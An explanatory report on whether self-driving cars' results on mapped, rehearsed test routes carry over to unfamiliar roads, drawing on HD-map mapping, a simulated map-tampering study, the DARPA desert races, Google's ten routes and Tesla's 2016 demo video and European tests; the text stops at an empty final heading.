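# Does self-driving performance on mapped test routes carry over to unmapped roads?

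## How self-driving cars use maps, and what counts as a new road

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate, based on data from cameras, radar and laser scanners. Developers have tested such cars in city traffic for more than fifteen years, and the public judges them largely by how far they drove without human help, how often they crashed, and how closely their planned paths matched a human driver's. These results come from particular places, often streets that the developers had already surveyed, driven many times, or recorded to train the software.

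Good performance on a familiar route is real, but it may not carry over to other roads. The difference between a system's score on familiar roads and its score on comparable new ones is called its generalisation gap. Measuring this gap requires a held-out route, which is a road that the developers kept out of mapping, tuning and training and used only for the test. People use "new road" to mean different things, from a street surveyed last week to a street for which the car has no detailed map. Distinguishing these cases requires some understanding of what the map does for the car.

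### What an HD map holds

A high-definition map, or HD map, is a pre-built record of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals that the car carries and uses to work out its position. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the map's contents as including the boundaries and centre line of every lane, the type and colour of the paint, and the positions of signs, poles and traffic lights. The industry usually asks for an accuracy of 10 to 20 cm, although Wijaya and colleagues know of no official international document that sets this standard. The map also covers road beyond the sensors' range, more than 200 m ahead and around corners.

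The same survey describes an industry scheme that sorts what a driver needs to know about a road into four layers by how fast it changes. Lanes, signals and traffic rules change over days or longer. Roadworks, lane closures and broken-down vehicles change over hours, fallen trees and illegally parked cars over minutes, and the positions of vehicles and pedestrians from one second to the next. A map made in advance can capture only the slowest layer. The car has to get the rest from its own sensors or from live reports.

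Making the map is slow. Waymo (2020), the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, described how its staff first drive sensor-equipped cars manually down each street. A lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected pulses, builds a three-dimensional picture, which the company processes into a map with lane lines, speed limits and signal positions. The map is checked before the fleet receives it. For public-road experiments with its research vehicle, *RoboCar* (2024), a university team mapped a test route of about 3 km in Kirchberg, Luxembourg. The team started with a cloud of laser points, then added lanes and their meaning in ordinary mapping software. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls HD maps costly and labour-intensive, because people must annotate the road geometry by hand and validate the result. Motional, another robotaxi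 developer, claims that machine learning has cut the time needed to map a city from weeks to days.

### Finding the car's place in the map

A map accurate to centimetres is of little use to a car whose position is uncertain by a metre, and satellite positioning is often that imprecise in cities because signals bounce off buildings. Most map-based cars use a solution that goes back to Stanford. In *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments* (2007), Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun proposed matching laser readings of the road against a stored map. Levinson and Thrun refined the method in *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps* (2010).

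Their map divides the ground into patches of 15 by 15 cm. For each patch it stores the average brightness of the reflected infrared laser light and how much that brightness varied between readings. While driving, the software lays the latest laser data over the map at every possible offset within several metres of the satellite position and scores each fit:

P(offset | scan, map) ∝ P(offset) × ∏ exp[ −(m − s)² / 2(σₘ + σₛ)² ]^α

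Here m and s are the average brightness of a patch in the map and in the scan, σₘ and σₛ are their standard deviations, and the product runs over all patches. P(offset) is based on the satellite reading and the previous estimate. The exponent α is smaller than 1 because errors in different patches are not fully independent. If cars kept passing over a patch during the survey, its σₘ is large and the patch has little effect on the result, so the method needs no separate step to remove traffic from the map.

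To test this, Levinson and Thrun mapped a large city block in July and drove it again three times in September, for about ten minutes in dense traffic. Matching against the July map cut the typical sideways error from 66 cm to 9 cm and the error along the road from 87 cm to 12 cm. They had no independent survey, so they calculated these errors against a slower, offline alignment of the same laser data. The figures therefore measure how well two related methods agree, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with surveyed positions. They then mapped a four-mile loop around a campus, with roads as narrow as 10 feet, and the car steered itself all the way around on the first attempt, in rush-hour traffic.

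Once the software has the car's position and heading, it can project the mapped lanes into the sensor view. *3D Point Cloud Processing and Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that this shows which lanes the car and the surrounding traffic are in. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) reports a position accuracy of 10 cm from the same kind of matching, and adds that the car therefore does not depend on any single cue, such as lane markings. This helps on a mapped street, but it also means that staying centered in a lane there does not prove the car could find the lane from its sensors alone.

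### One junction, step by step

Autoware, an open-source driving system, has public instructions for map-makers that show the division of labour in detail. Its *Vector Map creation requirement specifications* describe the map as required for planning routes, detecting traffic lights and predicting where other road users will go. One example is a left turn at a crossroads with traffic lights in Japan, where traffic keeps left.

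The map consists of lanelets, which are stretches of lane with a left and a right boundary. As the car approaches a left turn, its route already includes the lanelet that bends across the junction, and that lanelet has a tag for its direction. According to Autoware's *Intersection* page, the tag turns on the indicator, by default at 30 m plus the distance the car covers in three seconds. At 36 km/h that is 60 m before the turn. There is often no paint inside a junction, so the map-maker draws the boundaries as smooth curves of constant width, and the car follows the bend that the map-maker chose.

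Following Autoware's *Traffic light* page, the map-maker links the lane to its traffic light and stop line, and records the light's three-dimensional position and the arrangement of its lamps. Autoware uses these entries and the car's position to calculate where the light will appear in the camera image. If the map entry for a light lacks a subtype, the detector skips that light, even if it is plainly visible. Google had worked on the same approach years earlier. In *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, Fairfield and Urmson (2011) used a map to predict where lights would be and to record what each one controls. They used cameras to detect whether a light was currently red or green, since a map cannot record that.

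The map also records right of way. For this left turn, the entry lists the lanes whose traffic must give way to the car: those of the crossing road, which has its own signal phase, and those used by oncoming cars turning right. Without the entry, Autoware gives priority to every lane that crosses the car's path, so the car may wait at a green light because there are vehicles in a crossing lane, even if they are stopped at a red light. The map must also include all the lanes the car will never use, because the software predicts how other vehicles will move along them.

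The sensors still have to detect the colour of the light, the vehicles and their speeds, and a cyclist coming up on the inside of the turn. The map shows the pedestrian crossing and its stop line, but only the sensors can detect someone on the crossing. If they do, Autoware stops the car at the line until the crossing is clear. Roadworks are usually missing from the map, so the car has to recognise them from cones and workers in high-visibility vests. The software also combines map and sensor information. In an example from Waymo, the sensors detect a car approaching from the side and the map shows that this car has a stop sign, so the software can react early if the car is going too fast to stop.

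At a junction with no HD map, the car would have to work out the lane paths, the stop line, which signal controls which lane, and who has the right of way from its sensors or from what its software has learned about junctions in general. A drive through a mapped junction does not test its ability to do this.

### An altered map in simulation

In *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks*, Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could do by tampering with a self-driving car's map. They ran Autoware in a simulator, changing the map but leaving the simulated street alone, so the experiment is an equally good test of how closely the car follows its map when the map is wrong. They presented the work as still in progress at a USENIX symposium on vehicle security.

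The researchers used a map of Nishi-Shinjuku in Tokyo and picked one lanelet at a junction, 57 m long and about 3.0 m wide. The simulated car was 1.895 m wide, which left roughly 55 cm on either side, and they set 50 cm as the largest safe departure from its normal path. They then widened the lanelet in the map in steps and compared paths using the Fréchet distance. This is roughly the largest gap between two points moving along the two paths from start to finish, when their speeds are chosen to keep that gap as small as possible.

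| Lane width in the altered map | Planned path: distance from normal | Driven path: distance from normal |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | car stopped before its destination |

The first extra half-metre of mapped width moved the planned path by about half a metre, and each further half-metre moved it by about another quarter of a metre. A planner that aims for the middle of the lane would move its path a quarter of a metre for each half-metre added to one side, which fits the later steps but doesn't fully explain the first. In another trial, the experimenters extended the lanelet into the oncoming lane and drew a centre line along it, and the car kept strictly to that line.

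The driven distances are averages of only three runs, at one junction, with one driving system. Sato and colleagues note that a real car's combined sensors might make up for some map errors, and they leave the balance between the map and live lane detection to later work. So the result doesn't measure how often real cars would leave their lanes, but it does show that changing the mapped lane changed where the car went, even though the street stayed the same. Other systems that plan along mapped lanes likely have some dependence of this kind. *SafePlanner* (2026), a series of simulated tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software, describes a fault in which Apollo took a lane's width from the HD map, found a requested lane change unworkable, and dropped it without notifying the driver.

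### Four ways a familiar road raises a score

A supplied map is the most visible form of help a self-driving car can get. The teams that tested on RoboCar's route and the Stanford campus loop each mapped the road before the run, and both said so. Because the map is a separate file, researchers can also test directly how the car drives without it.

A second kind of help is stored inside the trained model, where it is harder to delete. Researchers train neural networks for online mapping, which is predicting the layout of nearby lanes from current sensor data without a pre-built map. If the training recordings include the test street, the network can link a building or sign in the image to that street's lane layout in the training data and reproduce it. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) argues that this is more like looking up a stored map than perceiving the road. Such location memorisation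 can be unintentional, and a car with no HD map on board may still benefit from it.

Engineers also adapt the software to the places where they test it. Waymo's *Getting the green light in Austin* (2016) describes how Google's team, before testing in Austin, Texas, noticed that most traffic lights there hang horizontally, whereas those at home in Mountain View are vertical, and collected more examples for its database. In Los Angeles, Waymo's mapping cars came across hundreds of mannequins outside clothes shops, which the software might have taken for pedestrians about to cross, and the company used such finds as training material. Some of this work will help elsewhere. But a score from Austin after the work there partly reflects local preparation, by an unknown amount, and the next city has its own oddities that nobody has collected yet.

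Finally, the developers may show only the attempts that went well. Suppose a car completes a route without help 30% of the time. If the team tries ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one clean run is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A film of that run would be genuine, but it would be almost no help in predicting whether the car would complete an eleventh attempt. Levinson and Thrun's remark that their car completed the loop on the first attempt is valuable for this reason, though it covers only one loop.

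If a robotaxi will only drive on streets its operator has mapped and studied, then its performance on those streets, with the map, is the right thing to measure, provided the operator counts every trip. But it is a mistake to use that figure to predict performance on other streets.

### Four claims about new roads

"The car can handle roads it has never driven" may mean that it can drive a new road after a survey team has mapped it. Waymo currently says that it maps a new area in detail before its cars begin operating there. Success in the new area shows that the mapping procedure works in another place and that the driving software can handle other layouts and traffic, but not what the car would do one street beyond the edge of the map.

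The claim that a car can drive a new road with no HD map is much stronger, but also ambiguous, because "no HD map" rarely means no map. Bansal puts this most bluntly in her title, *There's no such thing as mapless automated driving* (2026). She writes for TomTom, which sells maps to carmakers and so has an interest in that conclusion. Her point still holds in practice, because a car without an HD map may use an ordinary navigation map for its route, or stored speed limits. Anyone testing the claim should list the map data the car had. An unmapped street also isn't new to the system if its training data included recordings of that street.

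When a known road has changed, its map can mislead the car, for example by showing two lanes where there is now one. Waymo says that its cars compare live sensor data with the map, detect such differences, reroute if necessary and report the change to the fleet. This describes how the system is meant to work, and Waymo's account gives no figure for how often it misses a change. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* describes the reliable detection of every local change as an open problem. The altered-map experiment created the same conflict by changing the map instead of the road. There is some encouraging evidence, but only for localisation. At a demonstration on closed blocks of 11th Avenue in Manhattan, Levinson and Thrun's car stayed in the centre of its lane although the surroundings had changed considerably since the survey.

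Driving a known road in new conditions, such as snow, darkness or heavy rain, tests a car's sensors more than its knowledge of the place. Sato and colleagues expect a car to rely more on its map when snow or worn paint hides the road markings, which helps if the map is right. But the car must still find its position in that map, and Levinson and Thrun concede that severe enough weather can make it harder for their system to match sensor data to the map. Driving a known road in snow and driving an unfamiliar one in sunshine are therefore separate tests, and passing one doesn't show that a car can pass the other.

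### Words for describing a test

Developers restrict their cars to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and times for which they built the system. A domain might be one mapped district, at up to 60 km/h, without snow. The edge of the HD map can be part of the definition. Two cars with the same crash rate may therefore have very different abilities if one is limited to wide suburban streets and the other can drive across a whole region.

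During a test, a disengagement happens when the human driver takes over or the system hands back control. Developers often report the distance driven per disengagement. This figure depends on the car, how difficult the road is and how cautious the driver is. It can rise just because the team keeps driving the same loop and fixing whatever went wrong there.

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path. Older designs split the work into separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. As Bansal notes, the single network makes it hard to find out why a car acted as it did, and it is correspondingly hard to find out whether a good decision came from the present view or from memory of the place. The border between the designs is not sharp. Some end-to-end models predict a lane map as an intermediate step, though *MAP* (2025), which proposes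 a planner built around that step, complains that researchers rarely check whether the intermediate map is correct. (Sato and colleagues also use the phrase "end-to-end", but for a simulation of the whole driving system from planning to motion. Autoware, as they used it, is a modular system.)

The last distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop testing. In an open-loop test, the evaluator feeds the software a recording of a human drive and compares the planned path with the one the human took. The plan doesn't move the car, so if it drifts 20 cm to the left, the next image still comes from where the human driver was, and the error doesn't carry over. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car, in a simulator or on a road, so the next image comes from 20 cm further left and the error can grow. The altered-map experiment gives a small example, although it compared the planned path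 with the software's own normal path, not a human's. At a mapped width of 5.0 m, the difference between the two paths was 1.27 m, which fit the regular series of results before it, the last of which was 1.03 m. The failure appeared only when the simulated car tried to drive the planned path and stopped short of its destination.

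## The DARPA desert races and Google's ten chosen routes

Two early American tests of self-driving cars differed in how much teams could prepare for the route. In 2004 and 2005 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the Grand Challenges, races across the Mojave Desert. DARPA kept the course secret until a few hours before the start, and each vehicle had one attempt. A few years later, Google's founders picked ten routes on public roads, which their engineers could map in advance and try as often as they liked.

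### Why the course was secret, and what the teams received

DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains the race's military purpose. Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but the prototypes of the time often moved very slowly. DARPA wanted a vehicle that could average about 15 to 20 mph over the kind of terrain US forces met overseas. It offered $1 million to the fastest team to complete a 142-mile course from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, within ten hours.

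An army usually can't practise on the roads it will have to use in a war. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), an account of the car that won the second race, therefore describes the aim as a robot that could cross "unrehearsed off-road terrain". If the teams had known the course months ahead, they could have driven it by hand, recorded a safe path and programmed the robot to repeat it. This was a realistic concern, since DARPA's evaluators had singled out route recording and playback as one of the noteworthy techniques after the first race.

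The route stayed secret until about two hours before the start, when each team received a CD with a route file. In 2005 the file listed 2,935 waypoints by latitude and longitude and gave the width of the permitted corridor and a speed limit for each stretch. The corridor was 3 to 30 m wide, roughly following the width of the road, and speed limits ranged from 5 to 50 mph. The waypoints were 72 m apart on average over the 131.6-mile course, and closer together in the bends, so the robots never had to choose their own route across the desert. Thrun and colleagues call the race mainly a test of finding the road at speed and avoiding obstacles.

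No vehicle finished the 2004 race, and the longest run, by Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, covered about 5% of the course. Of the 15 teams that qualified, two withdrew, and four vehicles failed in the start area. The other nine covered between 0.2 and 7.4 miles. One flipped over at its first right-angled turn, and another became tangled in wire.

On October 8, 2005, 23 vehicles started on a different course, which began and ended in Primm, and five completed it. *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2005) reported that Stanford's car Stanley won the prize, by then $2 million, in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. Sandstorm took 7:04:50 and Carnegie Mellon's second robot, H1ghlander, took 7:14:00. Because the courses differed, the increase from 7.4 miles to 131.6 isn't an exact measure of a year's progress, but the change of course is unlikely to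 explain most of the increase.

### Carnegie Mellon's advance mapping

The 2004 Carnegie Mellon team tried to learn as much as possible about the secret course before it was revealed. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) describes a map of about 50,000 square miles around the likely race corridor. The team combined government road maps, elevation data and aerial photographs, some with pixels 20 to 40 cm across. They also drove many of the possible routes, recording their position to within a metre.

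They spent about 1,000 hours correcting the road data and found that they could not bring the whole region up to the standard they wanted. But they knew they would have at least two hours with the real route, so they gave up on a "perfect map" and built a system for making a "perfect route" in that time.

When the file arrived, a planning program divided the corridor into 1 m squares and scored each by its expected travel time. The program gave the most weight to the team's own reconnaissance, so it rated an off-road track that the team had driven above a highway that it hadn't. Fourteen people then each checked a separate section of the resulting path, moving points and adjusting speeds using the aerial photographs. The software also estimated the finishing time, so that the team's leaders could scale the speeds up or down to suit their race strategy.

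During the race, Sandstorm's sensors were supposed to correct this path where it ran into obstacles. They often detected the obstacles, but the software corrected the path too little, and the robot hit three fence posts that its sensors had registered. About 23 minutes into the run, it hit a boulder. The prepared path there was about a metre to the left of the road's centre. The sensors had found the road, but the team's settings let the robot adjust only within a corridor a metre wide, so it could not move over.

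Sandstorm's run ended at a hairpin bend. A sharp corner in the prepared path caused the software to discard the laser data, and the robot continued on satellite positioning alone. It cut the bend by 1.5 to 2 m, and its left wheels slipped off the edge of the trail, leaving it stuck. The team had driven this bend before the race, as a reconnaissance trace in its plot of the failure shows. This did not prevent the failure because the stored path was slightly wrong and the software had stopped using the laser data to correct it.

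Urmson and colleagues still thought good prior data greatly simplified the planning the robot had to do on the move, and they wanted to combine it better with the sensor data. Carnegie Mellon prepared its routes in detail again in 2005. Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) describe how the team used its knowledge of the terrain to set paths and speeds in advance for both of its robots.

### Stanford's learned perception

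Stanford also processed the route file before the race, but did much less to it. A program smoothed the waypoints into a drivable curve and calculated safe speeds for the bends, which took about 20 seconds on a laptop. Thrun and colleagues state that Stanley received no further information about the environment, so it had to use its sensors to find the road inside the corridor.

Stanford's car, Stanley, used five roof-mounted lasers to scan the ground ahead and detect obstacles up to about 22 m away. The software marked a patch of ground as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed too much in height. This went wrong when the car pitched or rolled, because an error of less than half a degree in its estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. In the team's test data, this method marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as an obstacle.

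To solve this, Thrun and colleagues modelled how the error grew in the time between two laser readings, and tuned the model on human driving. A person drove only over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles, then adjusted its settings until its own labels matched these as well as possible. The error fell from 12.6% to 0.002% on what they call independent data. They don't say whether the data came from a different stretch of desert, which matters for judging how well the tuning would carry over.

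Stanley needed to see further than 22 m to drive faster than 25 mph, so it used a camera as well as lasers. The software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just confirmed as drivable, then looked for similar colours up to about 70 m away. It kept updating these colours as the car moved, and in one trial it adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second. This is almost the reverse of memorising a location, because the car learned what the road looked like from the ground directly ahead and gradually discarded that knowledge as the surface changed.

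The camera affected Stanley's speed but not its steering, and it may have decided the race. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without it Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, roughly level with Sandstorm. The result doesn't show that learned perception was better than advance route editing, because the two approaches were compared in only one race, on different vehicles that finished 11 minutes apart after almost seven hours.

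### What the secret course held out

The 2005 course was close to a held-out route for Stanford. The team could not have tuned the car on the course as a whole, and the route file located the road only to within a few metres, so the car needed its sensors to locate the road more precisely. At Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest section, Stanley drove on average 66 cm to the right of the corridor's centre line. Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving that much further left would have ended the race in many places.

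The kind of terrain was much less of a surprise. Stanford had tested on the 2004 course, in the same desert, and later in the Sonoran Desert in Arizona. The team used the 2004 course to work out how fast the car would need to go, and used data recorded there to compare two ways of finding the road with the camera. Stanley had driven more than 1,200 miles by itself before the qualifying event. The average distance between serious failures had risen from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the car had none in the last 418 miles before the event. So the race tested whether this preparation carried over to another course in a similar desert.

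The race couldn't show much about other kinds of road. Even within the desert, the camera method that Stanford chose detected 69% of drivable ground beyond 50 m on flat roads but only 55% on mountain roads. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that their software could not tell tall grass from rocks, so the same car might have stopped in an ordinary meadow. The robots also faced no moving traffic. When one caught up with another, officials stopped the slower one, and the faster one drove around it as a stationary obstacle.

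Stanley also benefited from speed limits calculated before the start from the route file and the sharpness of the bends. These limits set its speed for 68.2% of the course. For the remaining 31.8%, the car slowed down further, mostly because of rough ground or because the camera found no clear road far enough ahead. These figures describe only speed, since the car steered by its sensors throughout, but they show that without the file it would have had to judge safe speeds for itself much more often.

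DARPA's secrecy about the route did even less to keep the 2004 course unfamiliar to Carnegie Mellon, because the team could record many of the roads DARPA might use. In this report's terms, the stretches the team had driven were familiar routes, even though it did not know beforehand that they would be part of the race.

The strongest feature of the races was that every start counted. DARPA's results list the vehicles that failed alongside those that finished, and no team could replace a bad run with a better one. But a single successful run can include errors that would have ended it somewhere else. Early in Stanley's winning run, its laser data stalled 17 times, creating imaginary obstacles, and four of these incidents caused large swerves. In one of them, the car drove briefly on the bank beside the road, which happened to be drivable.

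Qualifying for the 2005 race suggests how much repetition can change a result. The 43 semifinalists had several runs at a speedway in Fontana, California. Eleven (26%) completed the course on the first run, 13 on the second, 18 on the third and 21 (49%) on the fourth. Thrun and colleagues don't explain the increase, and repairs may account for part of it. Only the first run shows how the vehicles handled a course they hadn't tried before.

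### Google's ten routes

Google's self-driving project, the forerunner of Waymo, began in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon joined him. *Auto Correct*, Burkhard Bilger's 2013 *New Yorker* article, describes the project's early goals. One was to drive 100,000 miles on public roads. Another was to complete ten 100-mile routes in California, chosen by Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The routes included the hairpin bends of Lombard Street in San Francisco. A trip did not count if the person behind the wheel steered or braked even once.

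The engineers knew the routes in advance and could prepare for them. When Thrun announced the project on Google's blog in October 2010, he explained that a person first drove a route by hand to map it, as Waymo's staff still did a decade later. The self-driving car then drove the route itself, with a trained driver ready to take over. If a trip failed, the team could find out what had gone wrong, change the software and start the route again.

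The team completed the last of the ten routes in 2010, less than two years after the project began. Google does not appear to have published how many attempts each route took, and without that number the achievement is hard to interpret.

### What a pass after repeated attempts establishes

Repetition makes a clean run likely, as in the earlier example of ten attempts at a 30% success rate. With no limit on attempts, even a very unreliable car will pass eventually. If the attempts are independent, a car with probability p of completing the route needs 1/p attempts on average. A car that succeeds 90% of the time therefore needs just over one attempt on average, and a car that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50.

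The same calculation works for distance. If a car needs help at random, on average once every m miles, its chance of driving 100 miles without help is e^(−100/m). If the car goes back to the start after each intervention, its attempts to pass one route will total m(e^(100/m) − 1) miles on average.

| Average distance between interventions | Chance of a clean 100 miles | Average attempts per route | Average distance driven in attempts at all ten routes |
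|---|---|---|---|
| 200 miles | 61% | 1.6 | 1,300 miles |
| 50 miles | 14% | 7.4 | 3,200 miles |
| 20 miles | 0.7% | 148 | 29,500 miles |

Thrun said the project had logged more than 140,000 miles by October 2010. Most of that distance may have been unrelated to the ten routes, so the table doesn't estimate how well Google's car drove. It does show that even a car that needed help every 20 miles could have completed all ten routes within a fraction of that distance, without improving.

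Real failures are not random in this way, which is a partial defence of Google's test. If a car always brakes for the same overpass, trying again won't help until the engineers fix the problem, so completing a difficult route may be evidence of real improvement. But the fix might be a better way of recognising overpasses in general, or an adjustment to the map or settings that helps only at that overpass, and we can't tell which from the completed run.

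The test had other strengths. The founders chose the routes, so the engineers couldn't pick easy ones. A hundred miles is far enough to include many different situations, and ten routes offer more variety than a single demonstration loop. The goal made good sense as a target for finding and fixing faults.

Each pass shows only that one version of the software drove one prepared route once, in that day's traffic and weather. It doesn't show how often the car would fail on the same route the next day. Ten passes spread over many months also don't show that any single version could drive all ten routes, because a change that helped on the last route might have made the car worse on the first.

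To find the failure rate on the ten routes, the team would have had to stop changing the software, drive every route repeatedly and count every failed trip. The confidence limits would depend on the number of trips. To find the failure rate on other roads, the team would also have needed new routes, mapped in the same way but never used to improve the software, and would have had to report the first attempt on each.

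## Tesla's 2016 video and its later robotaxi service

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. As with Google's ten routes, the team had prepared the route and could attempt it as often as it liked. In Tesla's case, some information about the failed attempts is available from sworn testimony and a filing with the state of California.

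### How Tesla made the film

The testimony came from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of software for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He gave it in 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, and Reuters reported the main points in January 2023.

Elluswamy said that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had asked for a demonstration of the system's capabilities. The team chose the route beforehand and used a three-dimensional map of it. Drivers took over during test runs, and a test car crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot when the team tried to show it parking without a driver. In 2021, The New York Times had reported the mapped route and a crash, citing anonymous sources, but Elluswamy was the first Tesla employee to confirm how the company made the video.

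It is less clear how much the car depended on the map. TechSpot's *Tesla's director of software admits 2016 Autopilot demo video was staged* quotes Elluswamy as saying that the car used "additional premapped information to drive". The word "additional" suggests that the map supplemented the car's cameras and sensors, although TechSpot takes the quote to mean that the car did not use them. Elluswamy also said that Autopilot at the time could not handle traffic lights, yet the car in the film stops for them. If Tesla's map included the lights, as Google's did, the car only had to recognise the colour of each light, because the map gave its position.

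### Disengagements before the successful run

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and disengagements. Electrek's *Here’s the real story behind Tesla’s ‘staged’ self-driving video* reports that Tesla logged 550 miles and 168 disengagements for 2016, and that it drove all those miles in the few weeks before the film. The Drive gives an average of 2.94 miles between disengagements, which implies about 187 disengagements over 550 miles. Either count works out to only about three miles per disengagement.

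Electrek describes the filmed drive as a few miles long. If disengagements came at random, once every 3.3 miles on average, the car would complete a 5-mile route without one in 22% of attempts and a 10-mile route in about 5%. By the formula used for Google's routes, the team would have to drive about 66 miles on average to get one 10-mile run without a disengagement, so Tesla's 550 miles would be enough for about eight such runs.

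This is only a rough guide, because the team may have driven some of those miles on other roads, the software may have improved over the weeks, and a cautious driver takes over before it is necessary. But the figures fit Electrek's account that Tesla drove a set route many times so that the system could complete it once without a disengagement.

Tesla's later filings are little help in judging how the car improved. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla has driven a total of 562 test miles in California since 2016, so it drove nearly all of them in the weeks before the video.

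### Tesla's defence and the words on the screen

Elluswamy testified that the film was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. Electrek defends Tesla on similar grounds, pointing out that the film is unedited, that the car did drive itself on that run, and that Tesla never claimed to have done it without custom software and maps.

The video's caption, however, said "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", and added that he was doing nothing and the car was driving itself. Musk wrote on Twitter that the car drove with "no human input at all". Nobody has shown that these statements about the driving were false for the filmed run. The claim about legal reasons is much harder to defend. The driver had to take over every few miles on other runs, so he was there in case he had to do so on this one.

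The defence also assumes viewers understood they were watching a prototype. The caption is in the present tense, and the film followed Tesla's announcement that all its new cars would have the hardware needed for full self-driving. Fortune (2023) notes that neither the film nor Tesla's and Musk's public comments mentioned the mistakes or the crash. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Drive, Musk personally oversaw the film, including its opening text. Tesla, Musk and Elluswamy did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

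Electrek added in 2023 that a customer's car with Tesla's newer software could now drive the same route, but it described no test. If Electrek was right, Elluswamy was correct about what could be built. The 2016 video would still not show how the car of that time drove on any other road, or even how it usually drove on this route.

### What is known about route preparation today

Tesla now says its cars do not need an HD map. *Article 39*, a dossier supporting Tesla's application for European approval, describes how Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the driver-assistance software Tesla sells to customers, works. Eight cameras supply the view of the road, a neural network, trained on human driving, plans the path, and satellite positioning helps locate the car. The driver must watch the road throughout. A version of this software also runs Tesla's robotaxis.

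Several reports of varying quality describe local preparation. They don't contradict Tesla's claim about maps, because a car without an HD map can still benefit from such preparation.

The weakest evidence concerns survey cars. Tesla Oracle's *Multiple Tesla Model Ys with Robotaxi validation equipment spotted in Austin* (2025), from an enthusiasts' site, describes at least two cars with rooftop equipment in Austin, Texas, a month before Tesla's robotaxi launch there. One appeared to carry a lidar. The same site's *Tesla is mapping Austin, Texas for Robotaxi service and Cybertruck FSD* (2025) reports more such cars after the launch, but its only evidence that they were mapping is how the equipment looks. Briefly's *Tesla Robotaxi test units spotted in new region ahead of launch* reports two lidar-equipped cars in Gilbert and Scottsdale, Arizona, and describes their work as "ground-truth validation".

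In that kind of validation, engineers use the laser's distance measurements to check the distances that the software estimates from camera images. The same recordings could also go into a map or into training data, and a photograph of the car can't show how they were used. Pictures published by Teslarati make validation somewhat more likely, because they show what looks like the same lidar on Tesla engineering cars as early as 2020, long before Tesla had a robotaxi launch to prepare for.

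There is better evidence that Tesla drives repeatedly in a city before launching a service there. ArenaEV's *Tesla begins autonomous driving tests in Austin ahead of launch* describes a small fleet of Model Ys driving around Austin with safety drivers for some months, followed by cars with nobody at the wheel days before the planned opening. In autumn 2026 Tesla had been testing in Phoenix and Las Vegas for months but had not opened a service in either city. None of this shows how often the cars drove particular streets, or whether engineers adjusted the software to suit those streets.

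Business Insider reported in 2024 that Tesla gave extra attention to data from the routes of Musk and prominent users. If so, Tesla was improving its software most on the roads where its best-known drivers would judge it, and their videos would give other customers too favourable an impression. The software would then perform better on familiar routes even without a map. This claim comes from a news report, whereas Elluswamy, a Tesla executive, testified under oath.

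### Six European routes that Tesla calls new

Tesla directly denies route-specific training in one case. Between June and November 2025, its drivers tested FSD on one fixed route in each of six European cities: Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. In the dossier, Tesla states that the software "has not been trained on any of these specific routes" and presents the results as evidence that FSD can generalise to unfamiliar European roads.

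In the test, each encounter with a listed road feature, such as a roundabout or a pedestrian crossing, counts as a separate trial. The software passes a trial if the safety driver does not need to intervene. Tesla reports more than 230,000 trials, with pass rates of 99.2% at intersections, 98.9% at roundabouts, 97.5% at traffic lights and 92.9% at stop signs. It counted no safety-critical events.

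These are good results for roads the software had not trained on, if the claim is accurate, but nobody outside Tesla appears to have verified it. The claim also covers only the routes themselves, and the training data could still have included the next street or a junction on the route. Tesla had people drive nearly 2 million miles by hand in Europe to train and validate the software, including about 95,000 miles in the Netherlands and 160,000 in France. The dossier has no information on how close those drives came to the test routes.

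The number of trials also makes the test seem broader than it was. Tesla drove six routes, totaling only 222 km, 611 times, from 32 times in Copenhagen to 184 in Barcelona, with about 380 trials per drive. The 230,000 trials are therefore repeated visits to roughly 2,000 road features. The software failed to avoid bus lanes in 58 of 291 trials in one block of daytime results and in none of 252 in another, which suggests that failures cluster at particular places. Tesla's confidence intervals treat the trials as independent, so they are too narrow for predicting performance on other roads.

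Frequent interventions can also occur alongside a high pass rate per feature. Tesla's summary table lists 2,267 failed trials. If every drive covered its full route, the drives totaled about 22,900 km, with one failed trial every 10 km on average. The number of interventions may be lower than the number of failed trials, since one intervention at a junction could count as a failure for both the junction and its traffic light. It could also be higher, because Tesla left out interventions that happened between the listed scenarios.

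Finally, the totals combine first drives with later ones, and between drives, engineers may have tuned the software to those routes. Results from the first drive in each city would be much better evidence about new roads.

### The robotaxi service in late 2026

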